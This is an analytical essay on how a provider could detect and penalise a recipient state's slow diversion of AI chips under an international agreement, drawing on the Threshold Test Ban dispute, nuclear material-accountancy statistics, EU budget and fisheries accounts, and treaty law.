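The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) argues that the Soviets cheated. In 1977 the Carter White House ordered a new method that cut the estimates of Soviet test yields roughly in half, bringing them back under the 150-kiloton limit. Within a year the estimates had nearly doubled, and the Heritage Foundation counted 15 tests since 1978 that appeared well above the limit. These tests took place at the same site as the earlier ones, so geology could not explain the increase. Either the later tests were near 300 kilotons, or the Soviet Union had spent almost three years testing at less than half of what the treaty allowed, which the Heritage Foundation found incredible. In January 1984 Ronald Reagan told Congress that the Soviet Union was "likely to have violated" the limit. The Soviet government denied it.

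The comparison was good evidence that Soviet tests had grown but weak evidence that they had passed 150 kilotons, because any mistake in the correction would shift every estimate from that site in the same direction. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, blamed the accusations on a failure to allow properly for the differences between the sites. *Lies that stopped a test ban*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, alleged that the accusers had known from the start that the charge was false.

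The Office of Technology Assessment reported that, depending on the method, about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 could have estimates above the 150-kiloton limit, and that about as many American tests did by the same methods. A state that tests right up to a limit should expect some estimates above it. If the Soviet Union had set off twenty devices of exactly 150 kilotons, and the measurements were accurate to within a factor of two, the chance of at least one estimate of 225 kilotons or more would have been 92%.

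The office also thought that cheats could not rely on random error. With the same accuracy, a 300-kiloton test would be measured at 150 kilotons or less under one time in forty, and this would happen in three such tests in a row about once in 64,000. The argument holds for large excesses. In the chip example, a recipient that removed 4,000 chips in one quarter would stay within a band of 2,000 about once in 44 attempts. The argument is much weaker for small excesses, and the office conceded that a country could risk one or two tests slightly over the limit and explain them away as accidents.

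The office compared enforcing the treaty to enforcing a speed limit of 55 miles an hour. Police ignore a radar reading of 58.7 because radar and speedometers are imprecise, but they write a ticket above 65. By that standard, a reading of about 180 to 190 kilotons, or 20% to 27% above the limit, would indicate a likely violation. The office advised negotiators not to set a limit where small excesses would matter a great deal. An AI agreement should therefore set its cap far enough below the danger line that small excesses would not matter much.

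The dispute eased once the two sides agreed to measure each other's explosions up close. American and Soviet scientists ran joint experiments at both test sites, and new protocols signed in June 1990 allowed each side to measure shock waves on site for tests above 50 kilotons and to conduct inspections for tests above 35 kilotons. The treaty entered into force that December. By then, on-site calibration and new analytical methods had lowered the American estimates of the yields of past Soviet tests.

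The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *U.S. Capability to Monitor Soviet Compliance with the Threshold Test-Ban Treaty* (1990) ruled out any major Soviet violation. If the doubling after 1978 was real, the Soviet Union must therefore have been testing well below the limit before then, which the Heritage Foundation had refused to believe. But the committee could not tell whether the Soviets had complied fully or committed a few slight violations. It said that even under the new protocols, they could test slightly above 150 kilotons without the United States being certain. The committee was not very worried, because it saw little military reason for them to do so. An AI provider would have more reason to worry about small excesses.

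### The price of better measurement

On-site measurement reduced error in verifying the test ban, but it also let foreign personnel into secret sites. The Senate committee warned that Soviet intelligence might exploit the inspections and that nobody had fully assessed the risks at the Nevada test site. In July 1963, Nikita Khrushchev had withdrawn his offer of three inspections a year, saying the West would use them to spy.

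Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this problem is the main reason states so seldom limit their weapons. In their model, one state may secretly arm and another may monitor it under a deal. Monitoring must reveal enough that the first state expects to be caught if it cheats, but not so much that the second would do better to use what it learns to attack or arm itself than to keep the deal. When catching cheating requires more openness than is safe, no deal is possible. If openness were harmless, a deal would always be possible and would never require perfect monitoring.

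Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in three very different periods. In one, Iraq had no banned weapons left by the 2003 invasion, yet it had obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it feared the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. In another, between the world wars, the great powers managed to limit large warships, which spies could count, but not armies or air forces. They argue that the trade-off is worst when the restricted item is small, resembles civilian equipment or sits beside other secrets. AI chips are easier to count than germs, but the same data centre may serve companies, spies and soldiers.

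Their model includes missed violations but no false alarms. If false alarms are possible, an honest recipient has its own reason to let inspectors in, because more accurate counts make it less likely to lose its benefits by mistake. Under a band of two standard errors, it expects to lose 15 this way, so it would give up roughly that much to avoid such mistakes. A recipient with valuable secrets may still prefer that risk to inspections.

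Daley makes a similar argument about AI compute. An inspector checking that a training run stayed below a limit might ask about chip inventories, network traffic and the workload. The answers could also show how quickly a state can mobilise its compute, which sites do military work and how a leading laboratory organises its training. Even a series of summary reports could reveal the pace of a laboratory's experiments, and the monitoring state could analyse stored data later with better tools. Daley expects a loop in which the inspected state withholds data for fear of spying, and the monitoring state becomes less certain and demands more access. He proposes monitoring channels that separate proof of compliance from everything else and let the inspected state check the data collected. He says it is conjecture whether they would work against a determined government.

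Reading serial numbers reveals less than examining workloads, so the parties can probably reduce the error more for chip counts than for the split between training and inference. But even a perfect count would leave some error. If honest accidents vary by 500 chips a quarter, the standard error would still be 500 and the band 1,000.

How much error to accept is a political judgement, as the number of inspections was in 1963. In 1974 the American government considered accuracy within a factor of two enough to verify the test limit. By the late 1980s it wanted a factor of 1.3, and the Office of Technology Assessment noted that many people thought it had chosen the figure because its favoured new instrument could achieve it. Daley expects similar arguments over compute, with opponents treating every imaginable evasion as proof that an agreement is unverifiable. The parties should therefore write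 the width of the band, and the method for estimating σ, into the agreement before the first count. A provider that could change the band afterwards could narrow it to turn an ordinary reading into a breach, or widen it to excuse a real breach, as the Heritage Foundation accused the Carter White House of doing in 1977.

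## Keeping a cumulative account

A recipient that removes 625 chips a quarter will usually stay within any tolerance band wide enough to avoid flagging an honest recipient, so the provider has to judge several quarters together. Nuclear inspectors face the same problem with plutonium, and the methods below come from statisticians who worked on it in the 1980s and 1990s. Their evidence concerns nuclear plants, so applying it to chips and computing time is an extrapolation.

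### Material unaccounted for

Nuclear inspectors measure the material in one area of a plant, record what enters and leaves over a set period, and then measure again. They call this *material accountancy*. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Material Unaccounted For* gives the formula, which comes from the IAEA:

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the opening stock, X is what came in, Y is what went out and PE is the closing stock. The bracketed term is the amount that should be there according to the books. MUF, short for "material unaccounted for", is the unexplained balance in the running example.

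*Loss-Pattern Identification in Near-Real-Time Accounting Systems* (Argentesi, Hafer et al., 1982) describes the two extremes that inspectors have to cover. In an *abrupt diversion*, someone takes a relatively large amount in a short time, such as a week. In a *protracted diversion*, someone takes many small amounts over a long time, such as a year. Slow removal of chips is a protracted diversion. Tests that are good at detecting one extreme tend to be poor at detecting the other.

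### Testing the total

Suppose the provider accepts a 5% chance of falsely flagging an honest recipient at some point in the four years. If it spread that 5% over sixteen quarterly tests, each test would have a false alarm rate of about 0.3%, which would require a band of about 2,730 chips. A recipient removing 625 chips a quarter would cross that band in 1.8% of quarters, so the inspectors would have about a 25% chance of catching it over the four years.

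Alternatively, the inspectors could add up the sixteen balances and test only the total. Independent errors partly cancel, so the standard error of the total is 1,000 × √16, or 4,000, while the missing chips add up to 10,000. If the inspectors flagged any total above 6,580, they would wrongly flag an honest recipient 5% of the time and catch the cheat about 80% of the time.

Avenhaus, Beedgen and Sellinschegg (1985), in *Test Procedures to Detect a Loss of Material*, explain why no other test can guarantee more. They treat the problem as a game. The inspector picks a test with a given false alarm rate, and the diverter, knowing the test, spreads a fixed amount over the periods in whichever way is hardest to see. If a test gave some quarters more weight than others, the diverter would take more in the neglected ones. The total gives a missing chip the same weight whenever it disappears, so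 timing doesn't help the diverter. The chance of detection is

Φ(*M*/*s* − 1.645)

where *M* is the amount taken, *s* is the standard error of the total, and 1.645 corresponds to a 5% false alarm rate. In the example this gives 80% for any pattern of removals. Quarterly tests would almost certainly catch a recipient that took all the chips at once, but a recipient that knew about those tests wouldn't do that.

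Removing the same number of chips each quarter is hardest to detect only if every count is equally accurate. If accuracy varies, the diverter should take more when the counts are less accurate. Suppose the recipient replaces much of its hardware in one quarter, and the confusion raises that quarter's standard error to 3,000. The formula in the 1985 study implies that the recipient should take 3,750 chips that quarter and about 417 in each of the others. The guaranteed chance of detection falls to about 65%. An inspectorate should therefore send extra people when a recipient is moving a lot of hardware.

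The drawback of the total is that the verdict comes late. In the example it arrives at the end of the sixteenth quarter, when the recipient already has its 10,000 chips. Avenhaus and colleagues describe this as a conflict. Inspectors who want the highest chance of detection should wait as long as possible, but inspectors who want to act in time need intermediate tests. Shorter windows give earlier answers and weaker ones:

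| Balances added together | Total that raises an alarm | Chance of catching the even removal within four years |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 2,730 chips | 25% |
| One year | 4,470 | 51% |
| Two years | 5,530 | 67% |
| All four years | 6,580 | 80% |

Every row has the same 5% false alarm rate over the whole agreement, and each window starts again from zero.

A better compromise is to keep one running total from the start and check it every quarter. More checks create more chances of a false alarm, so the alarm level has to rise, but only to about 7,300 chips. This would catch the even removal a little over a fifth of the time by the end of the second year, more than half the time by the end of the third, and just under 80% of the time by the end of the fourth. Avenhaus and colleagues similarly calculated that, against the hardest pattern to detect, testing the running total after every period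 was always less than ten percentage points worse than a single test at the end.

### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

These figures assume that errors are independent from quarter to quarter. Suppose instead that a quarter of the error variance (the square of the standard error) comes from a bias that stays the same for four years. Each quarterly reading is as accurate as before. Over sixteen quarters, the standard error from the random part grows to about 3,460 chips, but the standard error from the bias grows from 500 to 8,000. The total then has a standard error of about 8,700, and the chance of catching the recipient drops from 80% to about 31%. With the quarterly tests, that chance drops only from 25% to about 22%, so adding up the quarters loses most of its advantage.

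Most counting errors cancel when inspectors add up the quarterly balances, because the closing count of one quarter is the opening count of the next. If inspectors undercount a site in March, it shows a shortfall in that quarter and an equal surplus in the following one. In the running total, every count drops out except the first and the last. If all the error in the example came from miscounting, the total after sixteen quarters would have a standard error of only 1,000, the same as a single quarter's. If it all came from random mistakes in the delivery and scrapping records, the standard error would be 4,000. If it came from the same mistake in those records every quarter, the standard error would be 16,000.

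*Evaluation of Simultaneous Testing Procedures for Nuclear Materials Control and Accounting* (Bowen, 1982), a study for the US nuclear regulator, compared tests that use the cumulative total with the single-period test that the regulator required. It simulated ten successive balances with a constant loss, 2,000 times for each of 216 combinations of loss size and error pattern. When errors in successive periods tended to have opposite signs, the cumulative tests were considerably better at catching small, steady losses. When errors tended to have the same sign, the single-period test did better. However, the single-period test also raised more false alarms in every case, which weakens this second result.

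Bowen thought errors with the same sign were probably unrealistic in nuclear accounting. Avenhaus and colleagues did find them in their model plant, because they assumed that nobody recalibrated the instruments.

### The 1985 simulation

The modeled plant extracted about 10 tonnes of plutonium a year from 1,000 tonnes of spent fuel. Inspectors calculated a plutonium balance every five working days, for a total of 60 balances over 300 working days. The standard error of each balance was 4 kilograms, half of the 8 kilograms that the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb.

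The standard error of the total over all 60 periods was 154 kilograms. Nearly all of it came from a possible constant bias of 1% in the inspectors' measurement of the plutonium entering the plant. About 15 tonnes entered in that time, so a 1% bias would be 150 kilograms. A constant bias in measuring the stock inside the plant did not affect the total, because it changed the opening and closing figures equally. If the inspectors had recalibrated after every period, the standard error would have been 20.8 kilograms.

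The study first considered losses that started or stopped partway through. The diverter took equal amounts in 40 consecutive periods in pattern A, in two blocks of six periods in pattern B, and in every fifth period, eight times in all, in pattern C. Avenhaus and colleagues compared two main families of test. One added up the raw balances, while the other first subtracted from each balance the value an inspector would expect from the earlier balances, then looked for a change. The table compares one running-sum test from each family, with a 5% false alarm rate throughout.

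| Pattern of loss | Total taken | Running sum of raw balances | Running sum of corrected balances |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 40 consecutive periods | 50 kg | 9% | 96% or more |
| B: two blocks of six periods | 50 kg | 9% | over 99% |
| C: every fifth period, eight times | 50 kg | 9% | 94% or more |
| Constant loss in all 60 periods | 50 kg | 9% | 5% |
| Constant loss in all 60 periods | 500 kg | 94% | 26% |

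Tests on the corrected balances are poor at detecting a constant loss, even though they look best in the first three rows of the table. They estimate the plant's normal error, so if a diverter steals the same amount in every period, they count the theft as part of that error. At 50 kilograms they did no better than chance. At 500 kilograms, enough for about sixty bombs by the IAEA's figure, the one in the table missed the loss about three times in four, and the best of the others missed it about half the time. In a version of pattern A that began in the first period, neither of these two tests gave a clear signal until the theft stopped. The running sum of raw balances detected the constant 500-kilogram loss as often as the best possible test would have, but even the best possible test had only a 9% chance of detecting 50 kilograms.

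The safest plan for a recipient is therefore to divert chips at a constant rate from the first day of the agreement. To counter this, inspectors need an estimate of their own bias that doesn't come from the recipient's sites. They could get one by having the same teams use the same methods at the provider's data centres, where the provider can be sure that no chips are missing.

Avenhaus and colleagues recommend running one test from each family and dividing the false alarm allowance between them. They warn that false alarms would get out of control if more and more tests were added. They assume in their simulation that the plant's operator reports honest figures. An AI recipient would have a strong incentive to falsify its records, so the provider should get delivery figures from chipmakers and exporters where it can.

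### Running sums that start again at zero

A plain running total works less well when the cheating starts late. An honest recipient can have a run of negative balances by luck, and if it then begins to remove chips, the earlier surplus hides the first removals. After eight honest quarters, the running total in the example has a standard error of about 2,800 chips, so a lucky recipient could easily have a surplus that large.

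The *cumulative sum* or CUSUM test, which the statistician E. S. Page developed for quality control in the 1950s, removes the cover. Burr, Jones and Wangen (1994), in *Multivariate Diagnostics and Anomaly Detection for Nuclear Safeguards*, give a version that amounts to this:

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − *k*)

Here *x*ₜ is the new balance and *k* is a small allowance that the inspectors subtract each time. They reset the sum to zero if it would fall below zero, and raise an alarm when it passes a level *h*. A common choice for *k* is half the loss per period that they most want to catch, or about 300 chips in the example.

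Suppose the recipient is honest in the first year, with balances of −1,200, −500, 300 and −900, and then begins removing chips, so that the next four balances are 1,000, 1,500, 700 and 1,300. The plain total ends the second year at 2,200. The CUSUM stays at zero through the first year and then climbs to 700, 1,900, 2,300 and 3,300.

CUSUM tests also need a different measure of false alarms. A test that runs forever will eventually flag everyone, so its designers set the *average run length*, the average number of tests before a false alarm. Burr and colleagues set theirs at 200, which with quarterly counts means an average of fifty years. Nearly two-thirds of their simulated false alarms came before the 200th test, however, and at that setting an honest recipient would have up to an 8% chance of a false alarm within four years.

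Burr and colleagues simulated leaks from a set of three tanks containing uranium, plutonium and acid. When the third tank leaked slowly, their best test took an average of 151 readings to raise an alarm. The average fell to 81 when the simulated thief replaced the stolen liquid with water, because the water also changed the concentrations. Similarly, if a recipient fills empty racks with older chips to pass a count, inspectors may detect the substitution if they also record the chips' power draw or memory.

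Argentesi and colleagues instead tested every run of consecutive balances. Sixteen quarters contain 136 such runs, but testing them all raises the false alarm rate less than 136 independent tests would, because the runs overlap. Their method was less likely to detect a loss than a test designed around the actual timing of the loss, but inspectors never know that timing. The method also estimates when the loss began and ended, which would help a provider check a recipient's explanation against events at the time.

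### An account for chips and computing time

The Department of Energy page distinguishes areas that hold separate items from areas that handle material in bulk. With items, the balance should be zero, and any other result is a sign of a problem. With bulk material, some difference is normal because measurements are uncertain.

Inspectors who scan every chip's serial number can list the missing chips, and the recipient must explain each one. The account should therefore record actual chips by model, and convert them to H100-equivalents only when someone needs a total. If inspectors convert deliveries with one table and stocks with another, a difference between the tables can look like missing chips. If a recipient takes delivery of a million H100-equivalents over four years, a 1% difference is enough to show a false shortfall of 10,000.

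Bowen's experience suggests keeping item-level records from the start. Bowen tried to estimate the error of the cumulative total from a real plant's inventory records but failed because they did not identify individual items, making it impossible to tell which material had stayed from one period to the next.

Computing time is more like bulk material, and it is harder to account for in one way, because inspectors can recount a stock of chips next quarter but cannot recount hours that have passed. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents has about 219 million chip-hours a quarter. If 1% of them, about 2.2 million, are unexplained each quarter, the total would reach the 24 million needed for the running example's hundred-day run on 10,000 chips during the eleventh quarter.

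Chip-hours are also a better measure of what missing chips can do. The example sets the danger line at 10,000 chips because that many could finish the run quickly. A recipient that removed 625 chips a quarter and trained on those it had so far would reach 24 million chip-hours during the seventh quarter, with fewer than 4,000 chips. Training on a small, growing cluster is awkward, and a developer in an open race would not wait that long, but a cheat has more time under a restraint agreement. A provider that takes this possibility seriously should add chip-hours to the account for every missing chip, for as long as it stays missing.

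Hidden chips stay useful for years, so the account should run for the life of the agreement. Clearing it every year would cut the chance of catching the even removal from 80% to 51%. In one version of Bowen's simulation, the cumulative sum restarted after each alarm even if the loss continued. That is reasonable for studying a test, but in an agreement it would erase about 7,300 missing chips from the recipient's account each time. Inspectors should remove from the account only what an inquiry explains, such as chips that turn up or a delivery that a clerk entered twice.

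If inspectors find more chips than the books show, either the records are wrong or undeclared chips have come in. A recipient could even bring in hidden chips early to build up a credit. A surplus should trigger its own inquiry, and the CUSUM rule prevents it from offsetting later losses.

In the example with a constant bias, independent recalibration every year would raise the chance of detection from 31% to about 60%, and recalibrating every quarter would restore it to 80%. When inspectors discover a mistake, they should also correct the old entries, as American analysts did with their estimates of past Soviet tests.

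Avenhaus's result applies to a set of sites as well as to a set of quarters, because the mathematics doesn't require the balances to come one after another. Suppose the recipient's chips are spread over sixteen sites, each with an independent standard error of 250, and the recipient takes 39 chips from every site each quarter. If inspectors tested every site separately each quarter, with the same 5% false alarm rate overall, they would catch it less than 9% of the time. Adding up all the sites and quarters brings the chance back to 80%. Companies may not want rivals to see their inventories, so they would have to report to a body that publishes only the total. The provider would also need to account for transfers between companies, or chips could disappear from one firm's books without appearing on another's.

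Even then, the provider needs more than one test. If it split its 5% false-alarm allowance between a quarterly test and a test of the running total, it would raise an alarm when the balance exceeded about 2,950 chips in any quarter or the running total exceeded about 8,450. It would then have a 98% chance of immediately detecting a recipient that removed 5,000 chips in one quarter, and about a 70% chance of detecting one that removed 10,000 evenly over the four years.

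### Two accounts already in use

The European Union keeps cumulative accounts of its members' conduct in at least two fields. One is budgeting, where each government agrees to a path for its net spending. Article 22 of the budget rules, which Lawplayer reproduces, sets up a "control account" for each country. Spending above the path in a given year counts as a debit and spending below it as a credit, and the balance is the sum of the yearly entries as a percentage of GDP.

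According to the European Parliament's summary, the European Commission must write a report on a country when the account shows a deviation of more than 0.3 percentage points of GDP in a year or 0.6 points cumulatively. This applies only if the country's debt exceeds the limit in the EU treaties and its budget is not close to balance or in surplus. A government that overspent by 0.29 points every year would never cross the annual line, but it would cross the cumulative one in the third year. Crossing either line leads first to a report, so both work like inquiry lines. Bowen studied the same combination for nuclear plants, testing both the difference in each period and the cumulative difference.

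The rules also leave out some spending that a government cannot directly control. The Council of the European Union's text excludes one-off measures, the part of unemployment benefits that rises and falls with the economy, and spending that EU funds fully cover. An AI account could similarly leave out chips destroyed in a fire, if inspectors have seen the wreckage.

The control account stops recording deviations when the Council has activated an escape clause for exceptional circumstances, and copying this feature would be dangerous. A recipient might ask for the same exemption during a war or a natural disaster. The provider could suspend penalties then, but inspectors should keep recording deviations, since chips that disappear during an emergency are still missing when it ends.

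The fisheries rules are stricter. Each country has a yearly quota for each stock, and the Commission deducts any excess from later quotas. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2158* (2025) lists the deductions for that year. Irish boats caught 612 tonnes of herring in one area where they were allowed 336, and the Commission doubled the excess of 277 tonnes and deducted 553. Danish boats exceeded their boarfish quota by more, 354 tonnes, but that was only 4.8% over the limit, so the Commission deducted only the excess. The larger multipliers apply only when the excess is above both 100 tonnes and 10% of the permitted catch.

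Repeated overfishing also led to larger deductions. Countries that exceeded the same quota in 2022, 2023 and 2024 had their deductions multiplied by an additional 1.5 if they were more than 10% over. Spain exceeded a haddock quota by 8.3 tonnes in 2024 and had 12.5 tonnes deducted. An AI agreement could apply a similar rule to a recipient that keeps finishing just over its limit. The provider would first have to allow for any constant bias in its own counts, because that would produce the same pattern in an honest recipient.

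The fisheries account carries debts forward and doesn't always allow credits. Germany had an old debt of 21 tonnes for one group of species, which the Commission let it repay over three years. Its boats caught 2 tonnes less than the limit in 2024, but the rules for that stock did not let it subtract the 2 tonnes from what it owed. The Commission may also reopen past figures if it finds errors or misreporting.

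Both accounts use figures that governments report, and neither requires anyone to judge whether a difference is real. The fisheries rules ignore excesses of less than one tonne because quotas are in tonnes, not to allow for measurement error. The rules show how to keep a balance over many years, but they help little with the uncertainty that makes small removals of chips so hard to prove.

In the fisheries account, a debt can also grow larger than the quota available to repay it. Spain's quota for common sole in one part of the Bay of Biscay was 5 tonnes in 2024, and by 2025 its deduction for overfishing had reached almost 33 tonnes. If a country has no quota left for the overfished stock, an earlier EU regulation lets the Commission consult the country and then deduct from its quota for another stock in the same area or of the same commercial value. A provider would need a similar rule if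 a recipient's missing chips exceeded its whole allowance.

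## Tying the account to the benefits

A running total of missing chips will not deter anyone until drafters decide how it affects the benefits. They could end all the benefits once the total reaches a fixed limit, or reduce them slightly for each missing batch.

### A fixed line or a sliding scale

Suppose every 1,000 diverted chips are worth 2 to the recipient, and it loses benefits worth 100 once 10,000 chips are missing. If inspectors measure perfectly, the recipient's best plan is to take 9,999 chips and stop, because it gains almost 20 and keeps all its benefits. The threat of losing those benefits does not deter it from taking the first 9,999 chips.

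Now suppose the provider withdraws 3 for every 1,000 missing chips. The recipient loses more than it gains by taking the first 1,000, and again by taking the next 1,000. It loses only 30 by taking all 10,000, so the total threat is smaller, but it applies from the first chip.

Small cuts in benefits are also easier for a reluctant provider to make. If the provider would lose 30 from full revocation, as before, and its loss is proportional to the cut, it would lose about 0.6 by cutting benefits by 1.9 in response to a step of 625 chips. That is far less than the 5 of harm the step does. The real loss would probably be even smaller, because the provider's inspectors would keep their access.

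A sliding scale also gives the recipient a reason to hand chips back, which full revocation removes. The refund should be partial, though, because a recipient that got everything back could borrow 10,000 chips for a hundred days, finish a training run and return the chips without penalty. The provider should restore future benefits but still charge for the chip-hours the recipient could have used.

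Measurement error changes the comparison. The table assumes that the provider settles the account once, after four years, using a running total with a standard error of 4,000 chips, and pays no bonus if the total is below zero. It shows how many chips a recipient would do best to take if 1,000 chips are worth 2, and if they are worth 6.4, the rate in the earlier example where 10,000 chips were worth 64.

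| Penalty | Chips taken if 1,000 are worth 2 | Chips taken if 1,000 are worth 6.4 | Average loss of an honest recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 at 10,000 chips | 2,800 | 6,200 | 0.6 |
| 4 per 1,000 chips | none | all 10,000 | 6.4 |
| 10 per 1,000 chips | none | 1,600 | 16 |

The fixed line works better here than it does with perfect measurement, because the recipient can't tell how close it is to the line and stops well short. This depends on the recipient expecting the provider to enforce the line. If the recipient thinks the provider would back down half the time, it takes 4,600 chips instead of 2,800.

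The sliding scale has to be steeper than before. About half the time, an honest recipient's total would be below zero, and then the first missing chip wouldn't reduce its benefits. The expected penalty for that chip is therefore only about half the rate, so the rate must be at least 4 per 1,000 chips to deter a recipient that values 1,000 chips at 2.

The sliding scale is also much harder on honest recipients, who lose something whenever errors run against them. This is Pearce's point about mild, frequent punishment. The provider can offset the average loss by adding a flat 6.4 to the package, which leaves the penalty for a missing chip unchanged. It can also reduce the loss by counting more accurately. If the standard error of the total were 1,000, the average loss at a penalty of 4 per 1,000 missing chips would fall to 1.6.

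### Paying for the last steps

A flat rate would suit chips of equal value, but most of the value comes from the chips near the danger line. Suppose the first 9,000 chips are together worth 10 and the last 1,000 are worth 54. At a rate of 3 per 1,000 chips, the recipient would not take 9,000, because it would lose 27 to gain 10. But it would take all 10,000, because it would lose 30 to gain 64.

The provider can fix this by splitting the benefits, so that a recipient loses 30 gradually over the first 10,000 chips and the other 70 only if it crosses the line. A recipient that has already taken 9,000 chips would then lose 73 to gain 54, and one that went the whole way from zero would lose 100 to gain 64. Without the 70 held back, a recipient that had already lost most of its benefits would be the hardest to deter.

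The provider can't wait until the account reaches 10,000 to cut the reserve, because the account leaves out any chips the recipient hid before signing. If 4,000 chips could already be hidden, as in the earlier calculation of the cap, the last cut has to come when the account reaches 6,000. After four years, an honest recipient would have about a 7% chance of reaching a total that high through error alone. The provider should therefore demand other evidence, such as a list of missing serial numbers, before making the last cut.

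Some benefits are hard to divide. A provider can cut a grant or an allowance of computing time by 4%, but it is unclear what a 4% cut to a security guarantee would mean. Divisible benefits therefore suit the sliding part, while a security guarantee suits the reserve, provided that the recipient believes the provider would withdraw the guarantee.

### When a penalty becomes a price

In the middle row of the table, at 4 per 1,000, a recipient that values the chips at 6.4 takes all of them and accepts the penalty. A government that cares more about AI than about the benefits may see the schedule as offering an acceptable exchange for the chips.

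The best-known evidence for this worry is Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini's *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), a study of ten day-care centres in Haifa. Six of them began fining parents who collected their children late. Lateness roughly doubled at those centres and stayed high after they dropped the fine. Parents seem to have stopped feeling guilty and started treating the fine as a price for extra time. States differ from parents and the fine was small, so the study shows only that a modest penalty can remove one reason to comply without supplying a strong enough replacement.

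If a recipient can keep the missing chips, it can accept reduced benefits in exchange for them. The agreement should therefore require the recipient to return the chips and should reduce its benefits until it does. Scher and colleagues say their council could order the surrender of hardware, extra monitoring and sanctions, but their list doesn't mention reducing the benefits that drew the recipient in.

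A repeating charge penalizes chips taken late less than chips taken early. At 0.25 a quarter per 1,000 chips, the charges on a batch of 1,000 taken in the first quarter total 4 by the end of year four, but only 1 if the batch is taken in the thirteenth quarter. Drafters also need a one-off cut, or a rate that rises over time.

No schedule of benefits will deter a recipient that values the forbidden capability above everything on offer. If the chips are worth 150 to it and the benefits are worth 100, the provider has to rely on sanctions or on making the chips physically hard to take.

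### Benefits already delivered

The provider can withhold only what it hasn't yet handed over. If it pays 100 in sixteen equal quarterly instalments, 25 is left after three years, which is about when the running total has an even chance of exposing a recipient that removes 625 chips a quarter. By the last quarter, the provider has only 6.25 left to deter the recipient from a step that completes something worth 64.

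Escrow keeps more of the benefits at risk late in the agreement. If the provider puts 64 of the 100 with a third party until the end and pays out the other 36 at 2.25 a quarter, the recipient still has 73 to lose after three years. At the start of the last quarter it has just over 66 to lose, which is enough to deter defection.

Under this arrangement, the recipient has to wait for its money. If it values money 5% less for each year of delay, 64 paid after four years is worth only about 52 today, so the fund has to earn interest for the recipient. Neither side should hold the money, because the provider could invent a breach to avoid paying. The provider shouldn't release the fund until inspectors have finished a final count, and after that it will have no leverage over the recipient unless the parties renew the agreement.

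What the provider can withhold depends on the kind of benefit. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Clare, Manning and Dennis distinguish three kinds: resources for developing AI, access to finished systems, and a share of the profits. They mention that leading states could make benefits conditional on joining a common governance framework, but don't say how that condition would work.

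Profits are the easiest benefit to put in escrow. Access to models or rented computing power can't be held this way, but the provider can reduce it within a day if the machines are in the provider's own data centres. Chips are the worst choice, because the recipient keeps them after a breach and they add to the stock that inspectors have to track. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that a US-led project could use the newest chips first and then pass them to licensed organisations in participating states. In an inducement regime, each such delivery would need its own inspectors.

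Chips that stop working without a renewed licence would solve much of the problem. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues describe licensing systems in which a chip needs remote permission to run at full power. The provider could then withhold some or all of a benefit it had already shipped. But they think this would require new chips and at least a few years' lead time, and a recipient would want proof that the provider hadn't hidden anything else in the hardware. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* treats a similar idea, in which signatories hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure, as the favourable case and plans for doing without it.

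Clare and colleagues also note that the threat may weaken because the recipient may get the benefits anyway. People in over 150 countries have downloaded open models, and the price of using advanced ones is falling. If a package worth 100 at signing is worth 40 two years later, a cut of 4% per 1,000 chips takes away 1.6 instead of 4, and diversion becomes worthwhile again. The provider would have to revalue the package regularly and top it up.

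The other difficulty is that the recipient comes to depend on the provider. A benefit that the provider can switch off gives it influence over the recipient, and a state that wants its own AI industry may refuse the benefit for that reason. Clare and colleagues note that some leading states would see this influence as an advantage. It does help deterrence, but a recipient that dislikes it will look for other suppliers, and each supplier it finds weakens the provider's threat to withdraw the benefit.

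*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) has three pillars, which are redistributing economic gains, transferring technology and stopping the spread of dangerous capabilities. This combination is close to the bargain in an inducement regime. Such proposals have focused on what to share and with whom, and much less on how to reduce benefits after a breach.

### What the law makes of many small breaches

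If the treaty contains no schedule, the provider falls back on general international law, under which small acts can add up. The main text is a set of articles on state responsibility that the International Law Commission, a UN body of jurists, finished in 2001. They are not a treaty, but courts often rely on them.

Article 15 covers the *composite act*, a series of acts or omissions "defined in aggregate as wrongful". The breach occurs when the state commits the act that, together with the earlier ones, is enough to make up the wrong, and it then extends back to the first act in the series. If the same rule applied to chips, a provider could reclaim benefits dating back to the quarter in which the removals began.

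The phrase "defined in aggregate" limits what the article covers. The commission's examples are genocide, apartheid and systematic racial discrimination, where the rule itself prohibits a pattern. But a rule against keeping chips outside monitored sites is broken separately by each removal, so the provider would have to prove each one. Drafters can avoid this by having the recipient promise to account for its chips to within a stated number over the life of the agreement. If more chips than that are unaccounted for, the recipient is in breach, and the provider needn't show which chips left in which quarter.

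Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, if one party to a treaty between two states commits a *material breach*, the other may suspend or end the treaty, in whole or in part. A breach is material if it repudiates the treaty outright or violates a provision "essential to the accomplishment of the object or purpose of the treaty". The second test depends on the importance of the provision, not the size of the violation, so even 625 missing chips might qualify. Lawyers disagree about whether a trivial breach of an essential provision is enough, so a provider would want that question settled before a crisis.

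The procedure is also slow. Under Article 65, a state that invokes a breach must give the others three months to object, except in cases of special urgency. In the running example, a recipient could move 3,000 chips in that time. The United States has signed the convention but never ratified it, although it accepts much of it as customary law.

Revoking benefits early is also risky. In the 1990s, Hungary and Slovakia went to the International Court of Justice over a joint project to dam the Danube. Hungary had stopped its share of the work, and Czechoslovakia, Slovakia's predecessor, had started to build an alternative that would divert the river. Hungary terminated the treaty in May 1992, and Czechoslovakia diverted the water that October. In 1997 the court held that Czechoslovakia had not acted unlawfully by building the works and had broken the treaty only when it diverted the river, so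 Hungary had terminated too soon. A provider that revoked benefits because a recipient had built an empty, unregistered data centre could lose on the same reasoning, unless the treaty forbade its construction.

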